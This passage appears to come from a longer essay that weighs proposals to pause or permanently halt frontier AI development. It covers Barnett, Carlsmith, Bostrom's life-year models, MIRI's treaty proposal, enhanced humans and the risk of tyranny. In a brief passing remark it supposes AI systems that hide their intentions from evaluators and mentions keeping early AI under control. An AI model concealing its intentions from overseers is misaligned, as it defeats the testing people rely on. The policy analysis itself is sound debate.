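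Plan A's openness makes it depend even more on finding the chips. Frontier training centres would publish their architectures, training methods and alignment techniques, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group. Publishing these should speed up safety research, but it would also give a secret project the best methods available and leave the two countries nearly equal. In Gan's model, agreements between equals are harder to sustain. Cooperation lasts through month 12.4 if a secret program needs to gain the equivalent of 12 months' full-speed progress for a decisive lead, but the countries never agree if six months' progress is enough.

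Alexander considers political collapse the biggest risk of going too slowly. The START and New START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for decades, but Russia and the United States stopped cooperating in 2023 because of Ukraine, and the last treaty expired in 2026. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. He concludes that the two countries should get what they want from an AI agreement within a decade or two. The people who wrote the plan told Axios' *First look* (2026) that people can't stave off superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready.

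### How a temporary pause could become indefinite

Matthew Barnett (not the Barnett of Barnett and Scher) argued in 2023 that a pause might easily last too long. He put the chance of an "indefinite" pause at between 10 and 50 percent. He defined this as legal restrictions with no fixed end date that delay advanced AI by more than ten years, so an open-ended pause that lasted 15 years would count.

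He described three ways it could happen. Governments might ban advanced AI outright, as many have banned human cloning. They might extend a pause meant to be short, as Germany did with its nuclear moratorium. Or they might keep AI legal under rules so strict that nobody could comply. His example was American nuclear power, where companies may still build plants but capacity has hardly grown since 1990.

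Barnett expected a pause to be extended by default. If people fear that an AI will hide its intentions even under close examination, no test can prove it safe. He thought developers couldn't meet a standard of proof in six months and doubted they could in decades. A growing overhang would give people more reason to extend the pause each time. Other groups, such as workers who expect AI to take their jobs, might also support extending it.

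This seems right about pauses that end only on proof of safety, but less convincing about moratoria in general. Barnett counts the 1958 halt to nuclear tests among the moratoria that governments later turned into lasting bans, but that halt broke down before governments agreed on a narrower treaty. Bans on cloning and on editing human embryos have lasted better, but no country expects to fall behind its rivals militarily by observing them.

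Barnett himself thought that sustaining a pause for more than a few decades would be extremely difficult. He pointed out that governments can't even eliminate tax havens, and the reward for breaking an AI pause would be far greater. The price of computing has halved every two or three years, so a ban that made hardware 11 times as expensive might lose its effect within a decade. He estimated that someone could eventually train a human-level AI with about 10²⁴ FLOP, which cost around $1 million in 2023. Stopping everyone from doing that would plausibly take a global police state. His essay is therefore a better argument that a pause could last 10 or 20 years longer than intended than that it could last forever.

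People discussing Plan A have raised a similar worry about a harsher alternative, in which governments dismantle the AI chip supply chain. By 2040, the economy might have recovered and people might have learned to live without the chips, while talks about how to restart safely continued without a foreseeable end.

### Carlsmith's case for a few years

Carlsmith shares some of Barnett's doubts but still wants governments to be able to pause. He thinks a large coalition could verify limits on computing power well enough to be reasonably confident, for at least a few years, that nobody was building a potentially world-ending AI. He is much more doubtful about a pause of several decades. A member might withdraw after a change of government, and inspectors can find a data centre far more easily than a small team improving algorithms. The Soviet Union ran an enormous biological weapons program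 for years after signing a treaty banning them. Carlsmith thinks deciding never to build superintelligence would be a serious mistake, and that people won't have that option in practice because they won't restrain themselves reliably enough.

MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a pause that could need to last for decades, so Carlsmith's view implies that it would probably fail before achieving its purpose. But he argues that even limited or temporary success could make a significant difference, because the first few years are the most valuable for alignment research. If each year removes a quarter of the remaining risk, as in the earlier example, a three-year pause removes 58 percent of the risk from restarting, and another three years remove only 24 percent more of the original risk.

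He would also rather restart in stages than have one long pause followed by an unrestricted race, and regulators could adjust the safety standard for each stage if illicit projects were catching up. This makes a pause less likely to continue by default, because the rules include a way to proceed. But rival countries might find it harder to agree on how to restart than to agree to stop. Assessors would need to see a country's most sensitive methods to judge whether its next model was safe, and the United States would presumably assume that anything it showed to an international body would reach China.

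Carlsmith responds to the demand for proof by weighing the benefit of another year's pause against the risks of waiting, as in Binder's model. Like Binder, he puts the background risk of existential catastrophe at about 0.1 percent a year, and he puts the average person's risk of dying at about 0.75 percent. Waiting is therefore worthwhile as long as each year lowers the risk from misaligned AI by some minimum amount, roughly between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. If the risk starts at 40 percent and falls by a quarter each year, the pause should end after about nine years if the minimum is 1 point, and after about 17 if it is 0.1 points. If ending the pause required proof, it might never end, since some risk would always remain.

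### Choosing research that will be ready in time

Alignment research helps with a restart only if researchers finish it soon enough for developers to use it. Suppose a pause has a 20 percent chance of ending each year. The chance that it lasts ten years is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent, so a project that produces nothing useful until its tenth year will usually be too late. If the chance of ending is only 2 percent a year, the project has about an 82 percent chance of finishing in time.

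| Years the project needs | Chance of finishing if 20% of pauses end each year | Chance of finishing if 2% end each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 98% |
| 2 | 64% | 96% |
| 5 | 33% | 90% |
| 10 | 11% | 82% |
| 20 | 1% | 67% |

One ten-year project might deliver all its value at the end, while another delivers a tenth each year in forms developers can use immediately, such as better tests or training methods. If the pause has a 20 percent chance of ending each year, the gradual project delivers an average of 36 percent of its full value before the restart, and the all-at-once project delivers 11 percent. The all-at-once project would have to be more than three times as valuable to be the better choice. If the yearly chance is 2 percent, the averages are 90 and 82 percent, and it would have to be about a tenth more valuable.

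A project that is unfinished when the pause ends isn't always wasted. If dangerous models arrived 18 months after the restart, as in Gan's takeoff, researchers could use that time to finish, and the ten-year project's chance of finishing in time would rise from 11 to 15 percent. This assumes that they could keep working at the same pace while laboratories raced to develop AI.

Some proposals depend on slow work, such as Yudkowsky and Soares's plan to enhance human intelligence first. Carlsmith expects this to take more than a decade, because scientists have to develop the methods before there can be enhanced people, who then have to do the research. If the plan took 15 years, it would have a 74 percent chance of finishing before the pause ended at the lower rate and less than 4 percent at the higher one. He prefers to automate alignment research with AI, partly because it is faster. If AI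 could shorten a ten-year project to two years, the project's chance of finishing at the higher rate would rise from 11 to 64 percent.

A pause with a 2 percent chance of ending each year is still far from permanent. Development would have an 87 percent chance of restarting within a century, so alignment research would very probably be needed eventually, but researchers would have much more time to do it.

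In practice nobody would know the rate, and it might not be constant. Gan's model suggests that an agreement between rivals gets harder to keep as chips accumulate, while Barnett's account suggests that a pause becomes more entrenched. But researchers could learn something about the rate from how long the pause had lasted. Suppose they begin by thinking rates of 20 percent and 2 percent a year are equally likely. The chance that the pause lasts ten more years is then 46 percent. If it survives its first five years, the lower rate becomes nearly three times as likely as the higher one, and the chance of another ten years rises to 63 percent. A research program could reasonably start with projects that would produce results within a year or two and move more of its money into long projects as the pause held, unless failed inspections, a member preparing to withdraw, or other signs suggested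 that the pause was about to end.

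## What would be gained and lost if AI development never resumed?

A permanent halt would be better than a restart only if a world without advanced AI is nearly as good as the future advanced AI could bring. The lower the risk of restarting, the closer the two have to be, so successful alignment research weakens the case for never restarting.

A simple scale makes this precise. It doesn't come from any of the proposals in the debate and serves only to compare them. A catastrophe scores 0, a good future with advanced AI scores 1, and a permanent halt scores h. If a restart carries a risk R of catastrophe and otherwise goes well, its expected score is 1 − R. Ignoring the cost of delay, a permanent halt is better only if

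h > 1 − R

Suppose the risk is 40 percent now and a pause would lower it to 15 percent. A permanent halt is better than continuing now if h is above 0.60, but better than restarting after the pause only if h is above 0.85. Someone who puts h at 0.7 should therefore prefer a permanent halt to continuing today, but should want development to resume once a pause has lowered the risk to 15 percent.

Delay loses some of the value of a good future, but in this example pausing is still better than continuing now if the loss is less than about 29 percent, since 0.71 × 0.85 is about 0.60.

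### How much would people alive today lose?

Bostrom begins his 2026 paper with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. As in his models of when to pause, he counts only people now alive. He estimates that they have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence and 1,400 with it. The first figure is roughly global life expectancy at birth minus the median age. For the second, he supposes that medicine could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year, so people would live an average of 1/0.0007 more years.

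If launching has a probability x of killing everyone, it gives people an average of (1 − x) × 1,400 years. That is more than 40 years if x is below 97 percent. On the scale above, h is 40/1,400, or about 0.03.

The threshold is much lower if the medical benefits are smaller. If people could expect 60 years instead of 1,400, an immediate launch would be better only if the risk were below 33 percent, and h would be 0.67. If life also became twice as good, the threshold would rise to 67 percent.

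The 97 percent figure also depends on valuing a year of life a thousand years from now as much as one next year. At the 3 percent annual discount rate that Bostrom uses in later models, 1,400 expected years are worth about 33 years and 40 are worth about 18. This raises h to 0.56, so a permanent halt becomes better than an immediate launch once the risk exceeds 44 percent. Bostrom doesn't state this threshold, but his results are consistent with it. In his model, at that discount rate and with no safety progress, the best choice is to launch immediately at a 20 percent risk and never to launch at 50 percent.

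The table applies his formulas to four choices, with illustrative risks for the two pauses:

| Choice | Average years of life remaining | Discounted at 3% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Launch now at 40% risk | 840 | 19.5 |
| Pause for 1 year, then launch at 15% risk | 1,162 | 27.2 |
| Pause for 50 years, then launch at 5% risk | 410 | 19.0 |
| Never launch | 40 | 18.2 |

A short, productive pause is the best choice and never launching is the worst, whether or not future benefits are discounted. Without discounting, even a 50-year pause is ten times as good as a permanent halt, although about 71 percent of the people now alive would die before it ended. With discounting, the difference almost disappears because benefits 50 years away count for little, so someone who cares mainly about the next few decades has little reason to prefer a very long pause to a permanent one.

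Averages also hide conflicts between people's interests. Suppose advanced AI would add 20 years to everyone's life. A young person with 60 years left would gain from an immediate launch only if the risk was below 25 percent, but an old person with 10 years left would gain if it was below 67 percent. Bostrom points out that the poor and the sick also have less to lose and more to gain. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, and a permanent halt would give up whatever chance advanced AI had of saving people like them.

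### Would people accept this gamble?

Bostrom acknowledges that few people would take a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately, so his fuller model includes risk aversion.

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström raises a more basic objection, that Bostrom measures people's well-being and mostly ignores their preferences. Bostrom's calculation does not include Häggström's own concern for future generations, for example. To illustrate the objection, Häggström imagines asking an average person what risk of an AI apocalypse they would accept for the chance to live to 1,000. His guess, which is not a survey result, is that they would ask what the questioner had been smoking rather than answer 95 percent or even 1 percent.

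Jan Kulveit made a similar objection when Bostrom posted the paper online. He wrote that existing people want their children to have happy lives and don't want the world to end. Bostrom replied that he considers the paper's ethical stance only one component of a more plausible view. He had discussed concern for relatives and thought it roughly cancelled out, because people who want a delay for their children's sake may also want faster development for their parents' sake. He said the wish for the world not to end belonged in a separate analysis of existential risk, which he had put off and might never write.

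That wish could change the answer about a permanent halt. Suppose someone values humanity's survival after their own death as much as k extra years of life, and suppose that both a permanent halt and a good future with AI would secure it. Then

h = (40 + k) / (1,400 + k)

For h to exceed 0.85, the person would have to value humanity's survival (k) at about 7,700 years of their own life, or roughly 190 times their remaining life. But if they discount their own future at 3 percent, they need to value it at only about three and a half times their remaining life, which many parents might say they do.

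People disagree about whether the public cares that much. Oliver Habryka, another critic, argued that almost any politician would call it a catastrophe if everyone became infertile, even if everyone now alive lived happily. Someone else pointed to falling birth rates and to a survey in which people did not consider extinction uniquely bad. Bostrom added that governments spend far more on current citizens than on future ones. Habryka answered that caring less about future people is very different from not caring at all. He seems right, and the formula doesn't require anyone to care about future people as much as current ones.

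Habryka also thought that Bostrom's ethical assumptions largely determined his conclusion. He said the same reasoning implies that earlier generations should have gambled everything on a tiny chance of immortality. Bostrom defended working out what a single moral position implies, as he had done in older papers that start from the opposite position. This is a fair defence, but it also means that the 97 percent figure is not an overall judgment about what governments should do.

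Häggström's other main objection is about consent. Requiring everyone on Earth to agree before anyone built superintelligence would amount to a ban, and he thinks that might be asking too much. But he considers the support of a solid majority of the world's population a reasonable minimum. The paper doesn't discuss consent. In the online discussion, Bostrom said that people can study the trade-offs without first settling who should decide, and that the actual process will probably not be the most legitimate one.

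If AI development requires majority consent, that is a strong reason not to restart it without a mandate, but it gives little support to a permanent halt. A majority that refuses today might agree in 30 years, when the risk is lower, and under a permanent halt it could not choose to restart.

One commenter suggested that an AI that obeyed a few powerful people could leave everyone else in inescapable servitude, which might be worse than extinction and so score below zero on the scale above. This possibility would make a restart worse than 1 − R suggests. Suppose a restart carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe and a further 5 percent risk of an outcome that scores −5. Its expected score is 0.80 − 0.25 = 0.55, so a permanent halt would be the better choice if it scored above 0.55, rather than above 0.85. Alignment research may not reduce this risk, because such people would need an AI that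 reliably does what its owners want.

### Why future generations favour delay but not a permanent halt

Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) gives equal weight to everyone who might ever live, and argues that even a very long delay in developing technology can be worthwhile if it slightly lowers existential risk.

How much a delay would lose depends on how long the future could be. If a good future lasted a billion years at a steady level, a delay of 10 million years would lose 1 percent of its value. Lowering the risk of losing the whole future by one percentage point would be worth about as much. "Astronomical Waste" (2003) similarly estimates that a one-percentage-point reduction in risk is worth a delay of more than 10 million years. A pause of a few decades would then lose almost none of the future's value.

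The argument for delay works only if the delay ends, because it justifies losing a little time by the better chance of reaching a very large future. A permanent halt would give up whatever part of that future depends on advanced AI. If nearly all of it does, then h, the share that would remain, is close to zero, and even a very dangerous restart is better than none. The same ethical view can therefore support a thousand-year pause and reject a permanent halt.

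Conclusions this extreme make some people distrust the method. In a 2016 book, Häggström wrote that he felt "extremely uneasy" about politicians taking another of Bostrom's calculations literally. That calculation included future generations, and it valued reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point at more than 100 million lives. He now has the same fear about the paper that counts only people alive today.

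A permanent halt would also leave people exposed to other dangers, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics. Binder and Carlsmith both use a background risk of 0.1 percent a year, which implies a chance of existential catastrophe of just under 4 percent over 40 years and 63 percent (1 − e^(−1)) over 1,000 years. These risks therefore matter little in a calculation about people now alive but a great deal in one about all future generations. If the rate never fell, humanity would survive another 1,000 years on average, a millionth of a billion-year future.

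The rate of catastrophe might fall, though. If it halved every century, the total chance of catastrophe over all future time would be about 18 percent. If life without advanced AI were otherwise just as good, h would be 0.82, slightly below the 0.85 needed to reject a restart at 15 percent risk. Habryka expects that people who went without AI would soon develop much safer technologies and become better at governing themselves. Bostrom thinks the risk will probably rise as other powerful technologies emerge, and that aligned superintelligence could help people avoid wars and counter new bioweapons.

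The value of h for future generations therefore depends on what people could achieve without advanced AI. Someone who thinks humans could eventually make themselves wiser, cure most diseases and settle other planets without it might put h close to 1. Someone who thinks only superintelligence could end the danger from other technologies should put h close to 0.

### The case for a treaty with no end date

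People who want a pause that could last for generations mostly argue that nobody knows how long lowering R will take, rather than that h is high. Barnett and Scher want a moratorium to last as long as necessary, "be that years, decades, or centuries".

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the MIRI proposal, gives the fullest defence of this position. It accepts that a pause of about five years might be much less risky than a race, but adds that this might not be long enough. Experts disagree widely about how hard alignment is, so governments should prepare for a long halt and shorten it if the problem turns out to be easier. Mass unemployment, misuse and concentration of power could each take years to address, even if researchers solved alignment quickly.

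In their proposal, MIRI's researchers also reject the idea that AI could make a long halt unnecessary by doing the alignment research. Early systems might not be able to solve the problem quickly, and more capable ones would be more dangerous to use. The early systems would also have to be already aligned or safely under control. The researchers say relying on this plan would be an irresponsible gamble, though they don't claim it would fail.

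The scale shows why having no end date could be valuable. Suppose h is 0.7 and the risk of a restart is 40 percent. Research during a pause has an even chance of lowering that risk to 15 percent and otherwise achieves nothing. Ignoring the cost of delay, the scores are:

| Plan | Research succeeds | Research fails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue now | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Pause for a fixed term, then restart | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.725 |
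| Pause until the risk is low enough | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.775 |
| Halt permanently | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The open-ended pause does best because governments restart only if research succeeds, assuming they can tell whether it has. This advantage disappears if h is below 0.6, because restarting at 40 percent risk would then be better than staying paused.

MIRI's proposal allows for AI development to resume and suggests conditions for lifting the restrictions. The alignment field might need a record of solving problems over several years and an established consensus that its methods work on superintelligence. Governments might also require controls on misuse and a single, internationally monitored development project. These conditions are demanding, and the proposal leaves the details open.

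People would lose less from a very long halt if narrow AI could provide some of the benefits. MIRI's proposal would still allow specialised systems such as self-driving cars, and Barnett and Scher would allow narrow AI for biology and medicine. Bostrom considers a case in which people become confident that the rate of age-related decline will fall by 90 percent within five years. Waiting 50 years for safer AI might then make sense even for people now alive, because their risk of dying during the wait would be no higher than it is over about ten years today.

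Such advances would also raise h, though perhaps not by much on Bostrom's assumptions. If medicine doubled people's remaining years from 40 to 80, h would rise only from 0.03 to 0.06, since those years are compared with 1,400. Medicine would have to improve far more than that to make a permanent halt as good as resuming development, unless people discounted the distant future or valued something besides their own survival.

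### Could smarter humans end the pause?

Yudkowsky and Soares hope that the work of enhanced human researchers will allow the pause to end. Most science advances through repeated failures, which they think humanity couldn't survive with superintelligence. But in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they point out that Einstein worked out general relativity largely by thinking, decades before anyone could observe its effects on satellite clocks. People somewhat more able than Einstein might notice their own mistakes before an experiment exposed them.

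Another supplement, *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, adds that even if enhanced people couldn't solve alignment, they might design better treaties and institutions. These would make a long halt safer and more pleasant to live under, so enhancement could raise h as well as lower R.

*The Biosingularity Alignment Problem Seems Harder than AI Alignment* (2025) argues that enhancing human intelligence biologically could be more dangerous than AI. It describes using repeated embryo selection to create what is effectively a successor species, with IQs possibly above 300. Such people might not share everyone else's values, and scientists would need enormous advances in neuroscience to gain even as much control over their minds as developers now have over AI.

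This objection is much stronger against a new species than against the modest enhancement Yudkowsky and Soares describe. People slightly more able than Einstein would presumably grow up in ordinary families and have mostly ordinary human motives. But modest enhancement is less certain to solve the problem, and a government that had waited 40 years for it might be tempted to go further.

### Does lasting enforcement lead to tyranny?

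Bostrom warns that enforcing a pause could require a powerful control apparatus and push the world toward totalitarianism. Weaker enforcement would make a secret restart more likely.

Barnett and Scher, who advocate a halt, say that centralised control of computing power carries a major risk of authoritarian control, and they suggest arrangements that would require several parties to act together. They rate the overall risk of locking in a bad regime as medium under a halt, medium under continued light regulation, and high under a US government race to superintelligence.

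MIRI acknowledges that governments could abuse the powers it proposes for tracking chips and researchers, but argues that the present course is worse. Whoever built an aligned superintelligence might gain unrivalled economic and military power, and on current trends that could be one to ten people. MIRI also notes that governments already inspect nuclear facilities and restrict the publication of nuclear research. Narrow legal powers, transparency and shared international control could limit abuse.

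This is a reasonable defence of a pause but a weaker one of a permanent halt. The proposal compares its agreement with a race in which a private company builds superintelligence with little public oversight. After a long pause, the alternative to a permanent halt might be a cautious restart supervised by many governments, with much less danger of a few people taking control. The halt would also concentrate power, since the United States and China would be the only initial members of the council governing it.

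Some of the disagreement is about how intrusive enforcement would be. In *Isn’t this handing too much power to governments?*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that controls on AI need not intrude on ordinary people's lives any more than controls on nuclear weapons technology do. Frontier training currently needs so many specialised chips and so much electricity that inspectors can find it. The treaties they propose would bind governments as well as companies. But they warn that if chips and algorithms keep improving, meaningful AI development might be possible on a consumer laptop in ten years, so their assurance applies to a ban that starts soon.

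How long a ban could last also depends on how well it suppresses research. As algorithms improve, inspectors would have to monitor smaller and smaller groups of chips. MIRI's proposal estimates that the computing power needed for a given capability falls to a third each year, close to the rate Carlsmith cites. At that rate, a limit of 16 chips would shrink to a single chip in about two and a half years. If restrictions on research slowed the improvement to 10 percent a year, the same drop would take 29 years, and at 1 percent a year, about 280.

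MIRI's researchers doubt that governments could monitor consumer computers and say that doing so would be morally undesirable. This is why they want to restrict research, which they think is normally a bad idea. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, so interviews and whistleblower programs could cover most of them without watching everyone else.

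That might be enough for a few decades. A permanent halt would have to keep algorithmic progress at almost zero forever, or governments would eventually have to choose between monitoring personal computers and letting the halt fail. The number of people able to do the research might also grow over the centuries. The danger of tyranny therefore depends heavily on how long a pause is meant to last, and someone could reasonably accept the controls needed for 30 years but not those needed for 300.
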